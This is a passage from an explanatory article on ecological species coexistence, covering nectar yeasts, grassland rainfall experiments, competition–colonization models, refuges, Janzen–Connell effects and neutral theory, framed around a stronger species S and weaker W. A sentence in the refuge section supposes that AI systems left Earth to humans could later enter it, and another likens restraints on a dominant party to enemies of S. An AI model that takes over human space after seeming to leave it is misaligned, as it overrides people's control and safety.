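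### Nectar yeasts

Many ecologists assumed that relative nonlinearity was too weak to matter and studied only the storage effect. Letten, Dhami and colleagues (2018), in *Species coexistence through simultaneous fluctuation-dependent mechanisms*, measured both in four yeast species from the nectar of a Californian shrub. Pollinators carry these yeasts between flowers. Each new flower supplies fresh amino acids, which the yeasts use up. It may also have a different sugar concentration, which affects how fast each species can grow. Changes in sugar could therefore cause a storage effect, and the rise and fall of amino acids could cause relative nonlinearity.

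The team first grew each species alone at three sugar levels and eight amino acid levels, using 1,152 tiny samples of artificial nectar. They fitted growth curves of the same form as the one for S and put them into a model in which a fifth of the yeast moves to fresh nectar every two days. In the model, none of the six pairs coexisted with constant sugar, but two did when the sugar alternated between 10 and 50 percent.

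Letten's team separated the two mechanisms using a simulation method that Stephen Ellner and others published in 2016. Randomly shuffling the environmental conditions breaks the link between good conditions and competition, which removes the storage effect. Holding the resource at its average level removes relative nonlinearity as well. Letten told Stanford News (2018) that before this method there was no realistic way to measure how much each mechanism contributed.

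In one of the two coexisting pairs, *Metschnikowia reukaufii* needed fewer amino acids than *M. koreensis* and would have excluded it at a steady supply. *M. koreensis* had the straighter growth curve, so it gained from fluctuations in amino acids, while *M. reukaufii* lost. Relative nonlinearity alone would have led *M. koreensis* to exclude *M. reukaufii*. The storage effect benefited only *M. reukaufii*, so with that mechanism alone, *M. koreensis* would still have been excluded. In the model, both species persisted only when the two mechanisms acted together.

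The team then grew the yeasts together for 24 days, and the model predicted the outcome correctly in 83 percent of cases. With alternating sugar, *M. reukaufii* and *M. koreensis* were both still present at the end in three of four samples. In a repeat three months later, both survived to day 16 in all eight samples but to day 24 in only four. In the other pair predicted to coexist, one species excluded the other. The experiment therefore supports coexistence in only one pair, and it is unclear whether that pair would last, given the losses after day 16.

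The relative contributions of the two mechanisms are also uncertain, because they depend on how researchers scale the invader's growth against the resident's. When Letten and colleagues tried a different scaling, *M. reukaufii* no longer needed the storage effect to persist, but *M. koreensis* benefited even more from relative nonlinearity. In the four pairs that did not coexist in the model, relative nonlinearity still acted as an equalizing mechanism by narrowing the gap between the winner and the loser. It contributed more than the storage effect, which was weak or absent in those pairs.

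### Grass years and forb years

Ranchers and ecologists in California have long described "grass years" and "forb years" (forbs are herbs other than grasses). To test whether rainfall maintains this mixture, Hallett, Shoemaker and colleagues (2019), in *Rainfall variability maintains grass-forb species coexistence*, sowed a wild oat, *Avena barbata*, with a forb, *Erodium botrys*, in the foothills of the Sierra Nevada. They used retractable roofs to create growing seasons that were dry throughout, dry only early, dry only late, or wet throughout. Each of the four treatments had four plots, and each plot had ten subplots with different densities and proportions of the two species, for a total of 160 subplots.

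The team counted seedlings and seeds, then fitted the kind of annual-plant model that Godoy and colleagues used, with separate seed yields and competition coefficients for each of the four kinds of season. *Avena* could increase from rarity in all four, but *Erodium* could only when the early months were dry. In local weather records, half the years were dry throughout and another 12 percent were dry early on. When the researchers ran the model through 72 years of this record, both species had positive average growth rates when rare.

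Relative nonlinearity helped *Erodium* more than any other mechanism did, though it slightly harmed *Avena*. *Erodium* gained more in years with a dry start, when *Avena* competed with it less, than it lost in wet ones. The storage effect slightly harmed *Erodium*. Hallett's team concluded that *Erodium* needs variable rainfall to persist. But in their model it also had a positive growth rate when rare under constant average conditions, so variable rainfall may make its recovery faster and more secure without being essential.

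The estimates for *Erodium* are also very imprecise in the conditions that matter most. In seasons that are dry only in the early months, the estimated seed production of an *Erodium* plant without competitors is 157 seeds, with a standard error of 835. In seasons that are dry throughout, it is 23 seeds, with a standard error of 31. Hallett and colleagues checked their results by leaving out one set of plots at a time, but four sets are too few to remove much of this uncertainty.

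They also measured a somewhat different effect from the one in the example of S and W. Their version of relative nonlinearity is the effect of letting the competition coefficients change with rainfall, and they describe it as analogous but not equivalent to Chesson's. Measuring this effect does not show that the two plants' responses to a fluctuating resource differ in curvature, or that each plant changes the fluctuations in the other's favour. The experiment is better evidence that year-to-year changes in competition can help a weaker species than it is that Armstrong and McGehee's mechanism operates in a grassland.

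### How often it helps

In a 2026 review, Adler and colleagues found 35 usable estimates of relative nonlinearity in competition, from only four studies. Relative nonlinearity raised the invasion growth rate in an estimated 49 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 33 to 65 percent). They conclude that, unlike the storage effect, it is no more likely to stabilize a community than to destabilize it.

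Relative nonlinearity could have a strong effect even if only about half the estimates are positive. The same split would occur if it had no effect or if it strongly helped one species in every pair and harmed the other, which happens when the species do not change the fluctuations in each other's favour.

In eight cases the effect was large enough to decide whether a species could recover from rarity, and in seven of these it was positive. However, the eight cases come from only two studies, and the reviewers' definition of a large effect partly explains the result. If a species' invasion growth rate is positive, only a positive contribution can be large enough that removing it would make the rate negative. Researchers who study species that already live together will mostly find positive invasion growth rates, so most large effects they find will also be positive. The same problem affects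 the count of large storage effects.

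## Space, colonization trade-offs and refuges

Differences between places, like differences between years, can protect the weaker competitor. It may keep reaching open ground before the stronger competitor does, or it may live where the stronger one cannot.

### Reaching empty patches first

Levins and Culver (1971), in *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species*, treated a region as many similar patches, each able to hold a local population. They tracked the share of patches that a species occupies instead of counting individuals. Local populations sometimes die out and colonists start new ones, so some patches are empty even when a species has no competitors.

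In one patch model, a competitor in the same patch either raises a species' risk of dying out there or makes it harder for colonists to settle. Even rare species can exclude each other this way. If two species would each occupy 1 percent of the patches on their own, one can keep the other out of the whole region by slightly more than doubling the other's extinction rate in the patches they share.

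Ecologists often credit this paper with the competition–colonization trade-off, in which the weaker competitor survives by being the better colonizer. But the best-known version has a harsher rule, which Alan Hastings used in 1980 and David Tilman extended to many species in 1994. S immediately takes over any W patch that its colonists reach, while W can settle only in empty patches:

dp_S/dt = c_S p_S (1 − p_S) − m p_S

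dp_W/dt = c_W p_W (1 − p_S − p_W) − m p_W − c_S p_S p_W

Here p is the share of patches a species occupies, and m is the rate at which local populations die out. The colonization rate, c, is the number of patches that colonists from one occupied patch would settle each year if every patch were open to them. The last term in W's equation is the rate at which W loses patches to S. W does not appear in S's equation because S spreads as if W weren't there.

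On its own, S levels off when it occupies 1 − m/c_S of the patches, which leaves m/c_S empty. A scarce W then grows at the rate

c_W (1 − p_S) − m − c_S p_S = c_W m/c_S − c_S

This is positive when c_W is greater than c_S²/m. If m is 0.1 a year and S colonizes at 0.2, S fills half the patches and W needs a colonization rate above 0.4. If W colonizes at 0.6, it grows at 0.1 a year when scarce and ends up with a sixth of the patches. If S colonizes at 0.5 instead, it fills 80 percent of the patches and W needs a rate above 2.5. W has to colonize more than twice as fast as S in the first case and more than five times as fast in the second, because a more mobile S leaves fewer patches empty and takes over more of W's.

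The weaker competitor dies out if the stronger one is also the better colonizer. It dies out even if both colonize at a rate of 0.2 a year. When it is scarce, it gains 0.1 patches a year for each patch it holds by colonizing empty ones, but loses 0.1 to local extinction and another 0.1 to takeovers by the stronger competitor.

This conclusion assumes equal death rates. Cummings, Dahlin and colleagues (2025), in *Routing Functions for Parameter Space Decomposition to Describe Stability Landscapes*, give the general condition:

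c_W > c_S (c_S + m_W − m_S)/m_S

If W's local populations die out at a rate of 0.05 a year, half the rate of S's, W needs a colonization rate of 0.3 instead of 0.4. At that extinction rate, W can survive even as the slower colonizer if S can barely persist. For example, when S colonizes at 0.12, W needs only 0.084.

A patchy landscape does not protect competing species indefinitely without this kind of trade-off. *Rapid Diversity Loss of Competing Animal Species in Well-Connected Landscapes* simulated woodland birds that were alike in colonization, mortality and competitive ability. In all but one of the competitive settings, species kept disappearing until only one remained.

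### Many species on one trade-off

Tilman showed that any number of species can coexist in this model if their colonization rates are far enough apart. Such precise spacing seems unlikely in nature, so Miller, Clenet and colleagues (2024), in *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off*, asked what happens when the rates are random.

Each species excludes weaker competitors that colonize only slightly faster than it does. Ecologists call this range of excluded rates its niche shadow. In the first example, the shadow of S runs from 0.2 to 0.4. The upper edge of the next species' shadow is that species' colonization rate squared, divided by the upper edge of the previous shadow. If W colonizes at 0.6, a third species needs a rate above 0.6²/0.4, or 0.9, to persist. If W colonizes at 0.45, the third species needs a rate above only about 0.51, because W barely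 survives and takes few patches from other species.

The shadows shrink as more species are added along the trade-off. Miller and colleagues tested pools of two to more than a thousand species, with colonization rates drawn from four very different distributions. On average, about half the species persisted. In large pools, it was extremely unlikely that all the species would coexist, and just as unlikely that only a few would.

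The same species survived if they arrived one at a time from a fixed pool and could try again after failing. If every newcomer was a new species with only one chance, diversity kept growing, but very slowly.

The best competitor always persists, and every other species in a large pool has roughly an even chance of surviving, regardless of its competitive rank. This assumes that weaker competitors always have higher colonization rates, but real species can be poor at both competing and colonizing.

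### When takeovers are incomplete

The rule that S always wins a patch at once has drawn the most criticism. Yu and Wilson, in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, pointed out in 2001 that a seed cannot displace an adult tree. If adults keep their places until they die of other causes, and young plants compete only for the vacated places, the trade-off cannot produce coexistence by itself.

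In the simplest case, S, like W, can colonize only empty patches. The two species then share a single limiting factor, so the R* rule applies. If W colonizes at a rate of 0.6 and S at 0.2, W can persist with a sixth of the patches empty while S needs half of them empty, so W drives S out.

If S takes over a smaller share of the W patches it reaches, W can persist at a lower colonization rate, and below a certain share W can exclude S. When S takes over half of them, W needs a colonization rate above 0.3 instead of 0.4. When S takes over less than 40 percent, a W that colonizes at 0.6 excludes S.

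In 2006, Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues replied to the critics in *Coexistence in a metacommunity* with a model that relaxes the strict ranking and allows residents to keep their patches. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026) explains that the chance of a takeover in this model changes smoothly with the difference in colonization rates. A looser trade-off made coexistence less likely, and coexistence was impossible below a minimum colonization rate. Allowing residents to keep their patches limited how different the species could be, for the same reason that a very fast W excludes S in the example above.

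Miller and colleagues consider this reply fairly reassuring, because residents' ability to keep their patches can also favour coexistence, especially when the better competitor does not always win. Pillai and Guichard (2012), in *Competition-Colonization Trade-Offs, Competitive Uncertainty, and the Evolutionary Assembly of Species*, found that moderate uncertainty about who wins a patch allowed the most species.

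Takeovers also take time, and W can keep sending out colonists while S is still growing in a patch. In this respect, the classic model underestimates W's chances of persisting. Despite the criticism, the trade-off still seems to be a possible mechanism for coexistence. The exact threshold of c_S²/m is less certain, and it fits organisms that overgrow each other, such as fungi, much better than trees.

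### Looking for the trade-off in nature

Sousa (1979) followed three species of red algae on a boulder-strewn shore for two years. More of their local populations died out or became newly established than stayed the same size. The algae persisted across the boulder field by colonizing space that disturbances had recently cleared. The model describes this kind of turnover, but turnover alone doesn't show that weaker competitors colonize faster.

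Ecologists have found evidence of the trade-off in plants, bacteria, fungi, birds and insects, but Miller and colleagues describe the tests as mixed. Data on how common each species is do little to test it. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, proved that any set of abundances can be reproduced by some set of colonization rates, whichever species is assumed to be the better competitor. In the example where S holds half the patches and W a sixth, S colonizes at 0.2 and W at 0.6. The same shares would result if W were the better competitor and colonized at 0.12, while S colonized at 0.36.

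A 2016 study of trematodes, a group of parasitic flatworms, measured the species' competitive ranking and abundances, and concluded that the competition-colonization trade-off only partly explained the abundances. Hastings and colleagues reply that the trade-off could have produced them on its own. That may be true, but it also shows that a good fit to abundances is weak evidence that the trade-off caused them. Researchers have to measure colonization and takeovers directly.

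### Habitat loss and extinction debt

In the competition–colonization model, destroying habitat can eliminate the better competitor first. Suppose bulldozers permanently destroy a share D of the patches, scattered at random. Colonists that land there die. S now levels off at 1 − D − m/c_S, so it disappears once D reaches the share of patches that it used to occupy. With the rates from the first example (0.2 for S, 0.6 for W and a death rate of 0.1), the two species end up as follows:

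| Patches destroyed | Share held by S | Share held by W |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17% |
| 30% | 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 0 | 33% |
| 70% | 0 | 13% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Habitat destruction threatens the stronger competitor more because it sends out fewer colonists, so losing some on destroyed patches harms it more. The weaker competitor benefits at first, because each patch destroyed leaves the stronger one with one patch fewer. As long as the stronger competitor survives, the weaker one has as many patches available as before and loses fewer of those it occupies to the stronger one.

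Tilman, May and colleagues (1994), in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, reported that when many species compete, increasing habitat destruction eliminates them in order from the best competitor to the poorest, and that each further loss causes more extinctions if the habitat is already fragmented.

The extinctions are called a debt because they come long after the habitat is destroyed. Suppose 55 percent of the patches are destroyed. S can no longer replace its losses, even though it at first still occupies half of the remaining patches, three times as many as W. Once S is scarce, it shrinks at only 0.01 a year, so it takes about 70 years to halve.

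Loehle, in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited*, objected that this prediction depends on how the destroyed patches are arranged. If someone clears a single square block covering 9 percent of a grid of 10,000 patches, and colonists travel only to neighbouring patches, only colonists from patches bordering the block can land on destroyed ground. The surviving patches then lose about 0.7 percent of their colonists rather than 9 percent. The model therefore overestimates extinctions where large areas stay intact, and fits best where roads, houses or fields break up the habitat on the same scale as the species' movements.

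Loehle models repeated, patchy killing, such as slash-and-burn farming, by raising the death rate instead of removing patches, and the best competitors do even worse. If m doubles to 0.2 in the example, S disappears and W eventually occupies two thirds of the patches. But the order of extinction depends on what had allowed the species to coexist. In models where species persist because immigrants keep arriving from better habitat, the weaker competitors can suffer more.

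### Refuges

A refuge is a place that the stronger species cannot use. Suppose W has a patch of salty ground where S can't grow. W's density there, N, changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN(1 − N) − eN

where r is W's maximum growth rate in the refuge and e is the share of its population that leaves each year for ground held by S. If none of the emigrants return, W persists when r is greater than e. With r = 0.3 and e = 0.1, it settles at two thirds of what the refuge could hold. With e = 0.4, it dies out even though S never sets foot there.

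This condition does not depend on S's competitive ability, as long as S stays out of the refuge and does not change conditions there from a distance.

Emigrants can also make W look safer than it is. If the refuge could hold 900 plants, its population settles at 600 and loses 60 a year to the surrounding land. If W declines there at a rate of 0.2 a year, the emigrants maintain about 300 plants. A third of all W plants then live where the species cannot sustain itself, and they would die out if the refuge were destroyed.

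An island that S has not yet reached protects W only until S arrives, though it may look like a refuge. If S has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year, the island has a 37 percent chance of being free of S after 100 years and less than a 1 percent chance after 500. Measuring W's growth there is not an invasion test, because S is absent. The distinction between places S cannot enter and places it has not yet reached also matters for proposals that AI systems might leave Earth to humans, because the stronger side can still enter a place it has left alone.

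W can still persist only in places S has not reached, as long as new ones keep appearing. This happens in the competition–colonization model, where W eventually loses each patch it occupies but local extinctions keep opening others.

### Concentrating in good places

Most places are neither closed to S nor ideal for it. W can still gain if its population builds up where it grows best, which is what ecologists call fitness–density covariance. A population's overall growth is

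average growth across places + covariance between local growth and relative density

Relative density is the local density divided by the average over all places. Suppose S is present everywhere, and W multiplies by 1.3 a year in one valley and by 0.6 in another of equal size. If W were spread evenly, it would multiply by 0.95 and slowly die out. But if only a tenth of its offspring move to the other valley each year, about 83 percent of the population ends up in the better one. W then multiplies by 1.18, and the covariance contributes 0.23 of that.

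W needs its offspring to stay close to home, and in this example it declines if more than about 35 percent of them move to the other valley. The species must also prefer different places, or S would crowd the valley that W needs. For the effect to be stabilizing, a species must benefit more when it is rare than when it is common. This can happen because a common species fills its best sites, competes with itself there and spills over into worse ones.

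*Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* describes fitness–density covariance as a mixture of many older explanations, including the competition–colonization trade-off. A refuge can also be described as fitness–density covariance, since the weaker competitor is concentrated in the one place where it can grow.

The spatial storage effect does not require W to be concentrated anywhere. Suppose S and W are annual plants whose seeds scatter evenly over a whole region. W seedlings do five times better than S seedlings in a quarter of the places and five times worse in the rest. When W is rare, it multiplies each year by

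0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1.4

In the lottery model, W's invasion growth rate was −0.80 when the same odds applied to years instead of places and no adults survived from year to year. A bad year affects the whole population, but in a bad place W loses only the seeds that land there, and the good places make up for the loss. As in the storage effect over time, W gains because competition is weak where conditions favour W and not S.

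There is very little evidence on how much either mechanism matters in nature. In their 2026 review, Adler and colleagues found three studies that measured the spatial storage effect and none that measured fitness–density covariance. They had left fitness–density covariance out of their original search, so they searched for it separately in May 2025 and again found none. They nevertheless make the reasonable guess that it may be the most important single mechanism in many communities, because it comes closest to the common idea of how varied habitats support many species.

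### Random fluctuations across many patches

The patches do not have to differ permanently. In the preprint *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (first posted in February 2026), Al-Hiyasat, Swartz and colleagues simulated many strongly competing species in a network of patches. In some simulations, an individual harmed another species twice as much, on average, as its own. Under the Lotka–Volterra equations, one of two such species would usually exclude the other in a single well-mixed habitat.

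In the model, each species' growth rate could fluctuate randomly and independently in each patch. In a single patch, only a handful of species survived, and fluctuations reduced that number further. Linking many patches without fluctuations did not help. But with both movement between patches and strong enough fluctuations, every species persisted, and new species could invade without displacing the old ones. When movement was slow, fluctuations of about 10 percent of the growth rate were enough.

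A few species dominate each patch at any moment, but the dominant species differ between patches and keep changing. Immigrants from patches where a species is doing well keep it from disappearing elsewhere. If individuals move too freely, populations in different patches rise and fall together and the patches behave like one large patch, unless the fluctuations are strong enough to keep them out of sync. The number of patches also limits diversity, and the limit was roughly a hundred species for a network of 16 patches.

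This theoretical result has limited relevance to W. Al-Hiyasat and colleagues gave all species the same maximum growth and movement rates and equally strong fluctuations, and drew the harm that each does to the others at random. Some species got more favourable values by chance, but none had a systematic competitive advantage, as S does. The simulations therefore leave open whether fluctuations across patches could save a species that is at a disadvantage against its rival everywhere.

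## Natural enemies that suppress common species

A weaker competitor can also persist in a uniform, unchanging habitat if the stronger one has enemies that multiply as it becomes common. Ecologists have studied this possibility most in tropical forests, where hundreds of tree species often grow within a few hectares. In *Natural Enemies and the Maintenance of Tropical Tree Diversity*, Comita and Stump (2020) consider differences in resource use alone unlikely to explain this variety. The best-known alternative explanation is the Janzen–Connell hypothesis, which Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell proposed separately in 1970 and 1971.

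Insects, fungi and other enemies that specialize on one tree species gather around its adults, but do much more harm to its seeds and seedlings. Some live on an adult tree and don't travel far, so they attack the seeds and seedlings beneath it. Others spread through the dense crowd of seedlings around a parent. A seed therefore does better if it lands away from adults of its own species. Such places cover almost the whole forest when a species is rare, and become scarce as it grows common.

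### A worked case

Suppose a forest consists almost entirely of S, with a few W trees. When a tree dies, the surviving seedlings compete for its place, and each has an equal chance. Enemies kill a fraction a of the S seedlings that come up under S trees and leave W seedlings alone. If an S tree makes B times as many seeds as a W tree, it has B(1 − a) surviving seedlings for each one that a W tree has. A scarce W spreads if this number is below 1, which means

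B < 1/(1 − a)

If the enemies kill 80 percent of S seedlings, W can survive as long as S makes less than five times as many seeds. If S makes four times as many, an S tree has 0.8 surviving seedlings for each one from a W tree, so a W tree wins 1.25 places for each place an S tree wins. If 2 percent of the trees die each year, W grows by 0.5 percent a year and takes about 140 years to double. It eventually makes up about 21 percent of the forest, assuming seeds scatter evenly and W has no enemies of its own.

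If W also has specialist enemies, and they are as deadly as S's, niche overlap is 0.2 and the fitness ratio equals S's advantage in seeds. The limit on that advantage is still 1/0.2, or 5. W's enemies don't change this limit because few of them are around when W is scarce.

If enemies kill 80 percent of the seedlings of every species, an S tree still has four times as many surviving seedlings as a W tree, overlap is 1, and W shrinks by 1.5 percent a year. Connell originally argued that enemies preserve diversity by reducing competition among trees. Comita and Stump reject this argument for much the same reason that other ecologists rejected the idea that storms and fires preserve diversity just by killing part of the community.

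Holt (2017) notes, however, that natural enemies are more often generalists than strict specialists, and Downey, Lewis and colleagues (2018) make the same point about plant-eating insects in *Insect herbivory on seedlings of rainforest trees*. This weakens W's protection but does not necessarily remove it. If the enemies around S trees kill 80 percent of S seedlings and 50 percent of W seedlings, a W seedling is 2.5 times as likely to survive, which is enough to offset S having 2.5 times as many seeds. Enemies protect W only if they harm S more than W. The same condition applies to human institutions meant to restrain a dominant party.

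### Shared enemies and niche overlap

Enemies that attack both species can harm W rather than protect it. If S feeds a predator that also eats W, more S means more predators and therefore fewer W. Ecologists call this apparent competition, because the two prey species seem to compete even if they share no resource. Holt (1977) modelled a community whose prey species did not compete directly, and found that a shared predator could still eliminate some of them.

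Chesson and Kuang (2008), in *The interaction between predation and competition*, brought food and enemies into one model with three levels: resources, the species that eat them, and predators. Predators then enter the formula for niche overlap in the same way as food:

ρ = (Σ(c_S·c_W·w) + Σ(q_S·q_W·u)) / √((Σ(c_S²·w) + Σ(q_S²·u)) × (Σ(c_W²·w) + Σ(q_W²·u)))

The terms with c and w come from MacArthur's model. Here q is the rate at which a predator attacks each species, and u measures how much the predator's numbers rise when it has more prey.

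The two seed-eating birds in the earlier example had an overlap of 0.6. If a hawk attacks both at a rate of 4, with u equal to 1, overlap rises to (12 + 16)/√(56 × 26), or 0.73. If each bird instead has its own species of hawk, which attacks it at the same rate and ignores the other bird, the 16 drops out of the numerator and overlap falls to 0.31.

This difference decides whether W survives. If hawks are very scarce where there are no birds to eat, the fitness ratio is 2.0 in both cases, which is above the limit of 1.4 for a shared hawk but below the limit of 3.2 for separate ones. With a shared hawk, S is less numerous than before and leaves more seeds uneaten, so a scarce W bird finds 0.71 units more food than it needs. But the hawks that S supports take the equivalent of 1.71 units from each W bird, so W dies out. If those hawks ate only S, W would keep the whole surplus of 0.71 units,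 more than the 0.2 units it had without any hawks.

Chesson and Kuang concluded that predation and competition are equally able to promote or limit diversity. When the two have opposite effects, the stronger one prevails. Two birds with completely different diets can still have high niche overlap if the same hawk kills many of both.

### How much protection enemies can give

Janzen thought that the deadly zones around adult trees would force a dominant species to space itself out, leaving room for others. Comita and Stump cite a 1980 calculation that suggests this effect is weak. Even if no tree could establish itself within five crown widths of another of its species, only 27 species could coexist. It matters more that a species' seedlings survive better when the species becomes rare, which can happen without deadly zones.

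Enemies protect a rare species less when they stay close to its adults. Suppose W's own enemies kill 80 percent of the W seedlings beneath W trees, where half of W's seeds fall. Only 60 percent of W's seedlings then survive, even when W is scarce. In the worked case, W could withstand only a threefold disadvantage in seeds instead of a fivefold one. A species whose seeds travel far therefore gains more from being rare.

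The benefit also shrinks as the number of species grows. If 100 species are equally common and seeds scatter evenly, only 1 percent of a species' seeds land where an adult of that species stood. Enemies that kill 80 percent of the seedlings in those places kill just 0.8 percent of all the species' seedlings. A new arrival that escapes this loss can survive only if the others make less than 0.8 percent more seeds than it does. But if each tree's enemies spread over 20 places instead of one, they reach about 18 percent of the seedlings, and the new arrival can survive even if the others make up to about 17 percent more seeds.

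Theorists disagree about where real forests fall in this range. In *Janzen-Connell Effects Are a Weak Impediment to Competitive Exclusion*, Chisholm and Fung (2020) argued that natural enemies do little to stop stronger competitors from excluding weaker ones. Smith (2022) replied that several recent models, including theirs, depended on a particular assumption about how pressure from enemies builds up. When Smith let the pressure increase with the density of adults and fade with distance, the enemies maintained considerably more species. Smith used data from a Panamanian forest only as a loose guide to the model's values.

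### Experiments with seeds and seedlings

Ecologists test the hypothesis by placing seeds or seedlings at different distances from an adult of the same species, or at different densities, and recording how many survive. Hyatt, Rosenberg and colleagues (2003) combined the results of such studies in *The distance dependence prediction of the Janzen-Connell hypothesis* and found no general support for the prediction that survival improves with distance.

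In 2014 Liza Comita and others analysed a larger set of experiments and reached a more favourable conclusion. Seeds and seedlings had significantly lower survival near adults of the same species than far from them, and lower survival at high densities than at low ones. The effects were stronger for seedlings than for seeds, and they varied widely between studies. They did not vary with latitude but tended to be stronger in wetter places.

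A third analysis, led by Xiaoyang Song, again found no clear overall trend. In *How does distance and density dependence vary across life stages of plants?* (2021), Song concluded that the effects may be less pervasive than ecologists had thought, but that tree seedlings do suffer strongly near adults of their species. The two later analyses agree on seedlings, so this seems the safest conclusion. Malik, Edwards and Freckleton (2023), in *Distance and density dependence in two native Bornean dipterocarp species*, also found reduced seedling survival near adults in Borneo, whereas much of the earlier evidence came from American forests.

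Tests published in 2025 also gave mixed results. In *Declines of ebony and ivory are inextricably linked in an African rainforest*, researchers put ebony seeds 2, 20 and 50 metres from adult trees, in groups of 2 or 20. After two months, seeds near the adults had survived better than those farther away, the opposite of the prediction, though the evidence for this trend was weak. *Density‐Dependent Effects on the Reproductive Ecology of Trees in a Temperate Woodland* reports that hawthorns with few reproducing neighbours of their own species were more successful in the stages before their seeds dispersed, which fits the hypothesis better.

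Seedlings may survive poorly near adults of their own species because of natural enemies or because trees of the same species compete for the same resources. Suppressing the enemies is a more direct test of their role. *Tree species traits affect which natural enemies drive the Janzen-Connell effect* describes an experiment that did this in a temperate forest and followed 3,929 seedlings of 16 species in 180 small plots from 2015 to 2017. Where adults of the same species were dense, fungicide increased the number of new seedlings and their survival. Insecticide increased the number of new seedlings but had little effect on their survival, and large animals made no clear difference.

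This is good evidence that fungi suppress seedlings growing near others of the same species, but it does not show that the forest would lose species without the fungi. Comita and Stump explain that testing this would require removing all the enemies from a large area and waiting to see whether tree diversity declined, which is impractical because trees live for decades or centuries.

### Saplings in 23 forests

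Forest censuses cover more species than experiments do, but many earlier census estimates of how strongly species limit themselves may have been statistical artefacts. Ecologists often compared the number of saplings in a patch with the number of adults. If patches with more adults did not have proportionally more saplings, they inferred that crowding by the same species was killing saplings. But counting errors can create the same pattern and make these estimates too high.

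Hülsmann, Chisholm and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Latitudinal patterns in stabilizing density dependence of forest communities* by following individual saplings from one census to the next, usually about five years later. If neighbours have no effect, saplings die at the same rate whatever their surroundings, so errors in measuring the neighbours tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. When the team randomly shuffled the records of which trees had died, they found no effect, as expected.

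The researchers studied saplings with trunks 1 to 10 centimetres thick in 23 forest plots, each between 6 and 52 hectares, from the tropics to the temperate zone. For each species, they estimated how much neighbours of the same species raised the risk of death beyond the effect of crowding in general. Only this additional harm can favour rare species.

On average, saplings died more often among their own species at every site except one. Annual mortality was 6.6 percent higher in densely crowded spots (the third quartile of same-species density) than in sparse ones (the first quartile), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 10.6 percent. This is a relative increase, so a death rate of 2 percent a year would become about 2.13 percent. Over 50 years at this stage, a sapling's chance of surviving would fall from 36 to 34 percent. In the worked case, that drop corresponds to an *a*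 of about 0.07, which is enough to protect W only if S makes no more than about 7 percent more seeds than W.

This comparison probably understates the protection, because the middle half of the observed densities spans less than the difference between a forest full of S and one almost without it, and because enemies do most of their damage to younger plants. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect enemies of saplings to offset a fivefold disadvantage.

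Neighbours of the same species did not raise tree mortality significantly more in the tropics than in temperate forests, contrary to what Janzen and Connell had led ecologists to expect. Adding one small neighbour of the same species a metre away raised mortality by 0.41 percent in tropical forests and 0.26 percent in temperate ones. But in the tropics the increase was larger for rare species (0.76 percent at one tree per hectare) than for common ones (0.30 percent at a hundred), a difference not found in temperate forests.

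Hülsmann and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that density dependence keeps some tropical species rare. They acknowledge that causation could run the other way, for instance if a common species' diseases are already so widespread that one more neighbour adds little risk. Comita and Stump describe another possibility, that rare species may have lost some genetic variety in disease resistance, which would let infections spread more easily among them. A study of six tropical species found some evidence for this. If so, a species reduced to a few survivors could become more vulnerable when it needs to recover.

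Differences between species in how much they suffer from their own kind could also cancel the benefit. In simulations by Miranda, Carvalho and Dionisio (2015, *Lower Within-Community Variance of Negative Density Dependence Increases Forest Diversity*), forests kept more species when these differences were small. Other simulations suggest that density dependence tends to reduce diversity once its standard deviation among species exceeds about 40 percent of its average. In the real forests, the standard deviation was similar in size to the average, and 19 of the 22 sites with a positive average exceeded the threshold. Hülsmann and colleagues caution that their estimates do not correspond exactly to the values in the simulations, partly because year-to-year changes in enemy populations may inflate the variation.

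In *Long-term dynamics of density dependence reveals a more stable effect*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) analysed seven census intervals between 1981 and 2015 on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Among adult trees, the effect of neighbours on survival was less stable than their effect on growth, so a study of one interval may produce an estimate of the effect on survival that does not hold in the next.

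### Plant–soil feedbacks

A plant changes the fungi, bacteria and other organisms in the soil around it, and these affect the plants that grow there later. Ecologists call this a plant–soil feedback. It stabilizes a pair of species if each builds up soil organisms that harm its own seedlings more than the other's.

Soil organisms can be selective even within a species. In experiments on two tree species in southern China, which Comita and Stump describe, seedlings did worse in soil from beneath their own parent than in soil from beneath another adult of the same species. The difference disappeared when the researchers sterilized the soil. In an experiment in Panama, seedlings of less common species tended to suffer more from the microbes of adults of their own species.

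That last result suggests how a feedback can harm W. Suppose S and W make equal numbers of seeds and would be evenly matched without soil diseases, which kill 20 percent of S seedlings under S trees and 80 percent of W seedlings under W trees. If half of W's seeds fall beneath W trees even when W is scarce, and the other half escape the diseases, 60 percent of its seedlings survive. W therefore declines in a forest of S, where 80 percent of S seedlings survive.

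In their 2026 review, Adler and colleagues examined eight experimental studies that had measured how plant–soil feedbacks alter niche and fitness differences. The feedbacks could increase niche differences, as ecologists had long expected, but they often also increased fitness differences enough to outweigh this benefit and lead to exclusion. The reviewers therefore question the assumption that plant–soil feedbacks generally help species coexist. There is even less evidence on other enemies, since only 2 of the 24 studies that measured particular mechanisms had estimated how much natural enemies contribute to a species' recovery from rarity.

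## Telling stable coexistence from slow exclusion

The evidence on natural enemies is mixed, so some tropical trees may have no effective protection and may be disappearing too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose S and W each make up half of a forest, and an S tree leaves 1 percent more offspring than a W tree in each generation of 50 years. After 500 years, W would still make up about 47.5 percent of the forest. Anyone with only a few decades of records would think the two species were coexisting.

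### Neutral theory

Two species could also stay together for a very long time because neither has an advantage. The ecologist Stephen Hubbell built a theory of diversity on this idea in his 2001 book *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography*. He assumed that individuals of all species have the same chances of dying and reproducing. In his model, the community holds a fixed number of individuals, so a young tree can establish only where another tree has died. The species that fills the gap is random, and common species fill more gaps only because they produce more of the young.

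Abundances therefore change at random, which Hubbell called ecological drift, and species die out one by one. The community stays diverse if they die out slowly enough for newly evolved species to replace them.

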